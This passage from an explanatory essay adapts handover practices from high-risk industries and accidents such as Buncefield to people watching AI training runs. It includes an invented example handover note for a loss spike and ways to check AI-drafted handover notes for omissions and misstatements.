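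All the observed handovers were face-to-face conversations, lasting from about a minute in ambulance dispatch to 15 minutes in the nuclear plants. In every setting except ambulance dispatch, the incoming person read recent log entries first. Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* describes a review in which 12 of 14 papers on energy production listed reading the logs as a top priority.

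Several of the other strategies would be easy to adapt.

| What people did | Where | On an AI watch |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the team's view on possible changes of plan | Mission control | Record why the team decided against a restart, so the night watcher can answer a manager who asks for one |
| Briefed on-call staff for 15 minutes every day | Mission control | Brief the on-call engineers before they go home |
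| Took over the seat or the audio channel only when the handover was complete | All four | Display one name as the watcher in charge, and change it only when the next person accepts |
| Listened to other people's handovers | Mission control and ambulance dispatch | Let the on-call engineers listen in |
| Finished short critical tasks before handing over | All four | Don't change watchers in the middle of a restart |

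Mission control once delayed a handover for several hours while staff diagnosed a faulty power unit. On a night watch, a long delay would extend the shift of someone already tired. It would usually be better for both watchers to work on the problem during the overlap and then hand over.

Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any of these strategies reduce errors. They also found no case of staff repeating information back during a handover, although I-PASS requires it. The observers had collected their notes for other purposes and might have missed it, or the incoming staff's questions might have served the same purpose. Repeating information back takes little time, so it seems worth doing wherever a misunderstanding could cause serious problems. But it only works if the person handing over has the right information. At Texas City, for example, the man who had filled the tower had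 already gone home and could not be asked.

### A completed handover for a training run

The example below uses the loss alarm described earlier. The names and numbers are invented.

| Training run A | Saturday 23:00, Maya (afternoon watch) to Jonas (night watch) |
|---|---|
| State now | Running, with a loss of 2.19. No hardware alarms. |
| What is abnormal | The loss jumped from 2.10 to 2.31 at 20:40. It has fallen since but is still 4% above its earlier level. Cause unknown. |
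| What we have tried | 21:10: Maya paused the run, tested the processors, found no fault and resumed. 21:40: Luis, the on-call engineer, found no change in the settings. |
| What we have not tried | Nobody has looked at the data from around 20:40 or repeated the training from the 20:00 checkpoint. |
| Best guess | Luis suspects bad data, because the loss is falling by itself. |
| What we expect | The loss should be below 2.15 by 02:00. |
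| If that does not happen | Pause the run and page Luis if the loss is 2.15 or higher at 02:00, or if it passes 2.31 at any time. |
| Silenced alarms | Maya shelved the loss alarm at 22:15, until 00:15, because it kept repeating. Software will still pause the run if the loss reaches 2.52. |
| Checkpoint to keep | 20:00, the last one before the jump. Maya has protected it from automatic deletion. |
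| Open job | Luis will inspect the data by noon on Sunday. |
| Authority | Jonas can pause the run alone. Luis and Nadia, a manager from another team, must both agree to a restart. |
| Accepted | Jonas, 23:20. |

Jonas should look at the chart before he reads Luis's guess, so he can form his own view. He should then ask what else could explain the jump. A faulty processor might also cause a loss that rises and then recovers, and the hardware test could have missed it. He should also find out whether anyone made a change elsewhere at about 20:40, and whether Luis knows he may get a call at 02:00.

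The handover should also include a question about the silenced alarm. Until 00:15, the loss could climb from 2.19 to just under 2.52 without setting off an alarm. A temporary alarm at 2.25 would warn Jonas much sooner without going off repeatedly all evening.

Another weakness of the original alarm is that it compares the loss with its lowest level in the past six hours. After 02:40, that period will no longer include the time before the jump, so the alarm could clear even if the loss has not recovered. Jonas should therefore compare the loss with 2.10 for the rest of the night.

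At the end, Jonas repeats the most important points in his own words. He will watch the chart himself while the alarm is off, and pause the run at 02:00 if the loss has not fallen below 2.15. He is not allowed to restart it alone. Luis will inspect the data on Sunday morning. If Maya thought Luis was going to inspect it tonight, she and Jonas can clear this up now.

### Problems that no single shift sees

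A slow problem can escape notice even when every handover goes well, because each shift sees only a small part of it. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot north-west of London, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck two and a half hours before the overflow, so the alarms that depended on it did not sound. A separate safety switch also failed.

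The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, according to *Buncefield*, the official report by Britain's major-hazard regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called a contractor, and they did not always log the fault. *The Buncefield Incident* (2013) adds that the gauge was working when the engineer left, so he seemed to have fixed it. If the faults had been split evenly among the depot's eight supervisors, each would have seen fewer than two in over three months. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

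The handovers made the pattern harder to see. Supervisors tried to set aside 15 minutes for them, but the company did not pay for that time. The form covered only one of the three pipelines, and it recorded only the situation at the end of the shift, so it would not show a gauge that stuck at two in the morning and worked again by six.

Automatic repairs can hide repeated faults from the people watching an AI system in much the same way. Suppose software normally restarts a service ten times a week, and this rises to 20. With 21 shifts a week, the average goes from about half a restart per shift to about one, and roughly three quarters of shifts still have one or none. No single watcher is likely to notice the change, but a weekly count would show it. If restarts happened independently at the usual rate, a week with 20 or more would occur only about once in 290 weeks.

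An engineer who is off watch that week should spend an hour reviewing these counts, along with repeated alarms, shelved alarms, old open problems and the results of planted tests. A continuous record, like the logbook Meta published for OPT-175B, makes this much easier. The reviewer should compare the figures with those from several months ago as well as last week's. A false-alarm rate that rises by 5% a week will look normal beside the previous week's figure, but it doubles in about 14 weeks. The reviewer also needs the authority to order permanent repairs, or the same temporary fixes will continue.

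### Handover notes written by AI

An AI model can quickly draft a handover note from a whole shift's logs. The night watcher on the roster described earlier deals with about 16 alarms. If writing up each one takes three minutes and checking an AI draft takes ten minutes in total, the draft saves 38 minutes per shift. Over three shifts a day, that is almost 700 hours a year, or about 40% of one employee's working time. The draft can also include faults that software repaired during the shift, which a busy person might not write down.

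None of the handover studies described above tested notes written by AI, so they don't show how often such notes leave something out or get it wrong. Patterson and colleagues considered simpler automatic logs, which recorded changes in sensor readings. They recommended using these alongside a conversation but not instead of one, because the logs could not highlight important changes, unexpected events, unusual plans or urgent priorities. A modern AI model can try to highlight these, but its summary has to omit most of what is in the logs, and a reader can't tell from the summary alone whether it has omitted something important.

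Wrong statements are easier to catch than omissions. If every sentence in the draft links to the log entries it is based on, a watcher can quickly check a time or notice that "Luis suspects bad data" has become "bad data caused the jump".

To catch omissions in the AI model's handover draft, the watcher needs a separate list that the model didn't produce. Ordinary software can make this list by copying shelved alarms, paused agents, changed permissions and open problems directly from the systems that record them. If the list has five open problems and the draft mentions four, the watcher knows to look for the fifth. Both the list and the draft should rely on logs that agents can't alter.

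Some useful information, such as a phone call, a suspicion or the reason for not restarting a run, isn't in any log. The outgoing watcher should write these things down before reading the draft. Otherwise the draft may steer their thinking, much as wrong suggestions misled the radiologists described earlier. Writing also makes a watcher think through the shift, so someone who only approves drafts may understand less of what happened and be less able to answer the next person's questions.

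An organisation can measure omissions by having the model write notes for past shifts whose open problems are known. If the notes leave out 4 of 200 problems, the omission rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. With five open problems per shift, a 2% rate would mean about two omissions a week. The organisation should also check the notes that people wrote for the same shifts, because a tired watcher may leave out more than the model does. The kind of problem omitted matters as well as the number, since omitting one silenced alarm could do more harm than omitting ten faults that software has already fixed.
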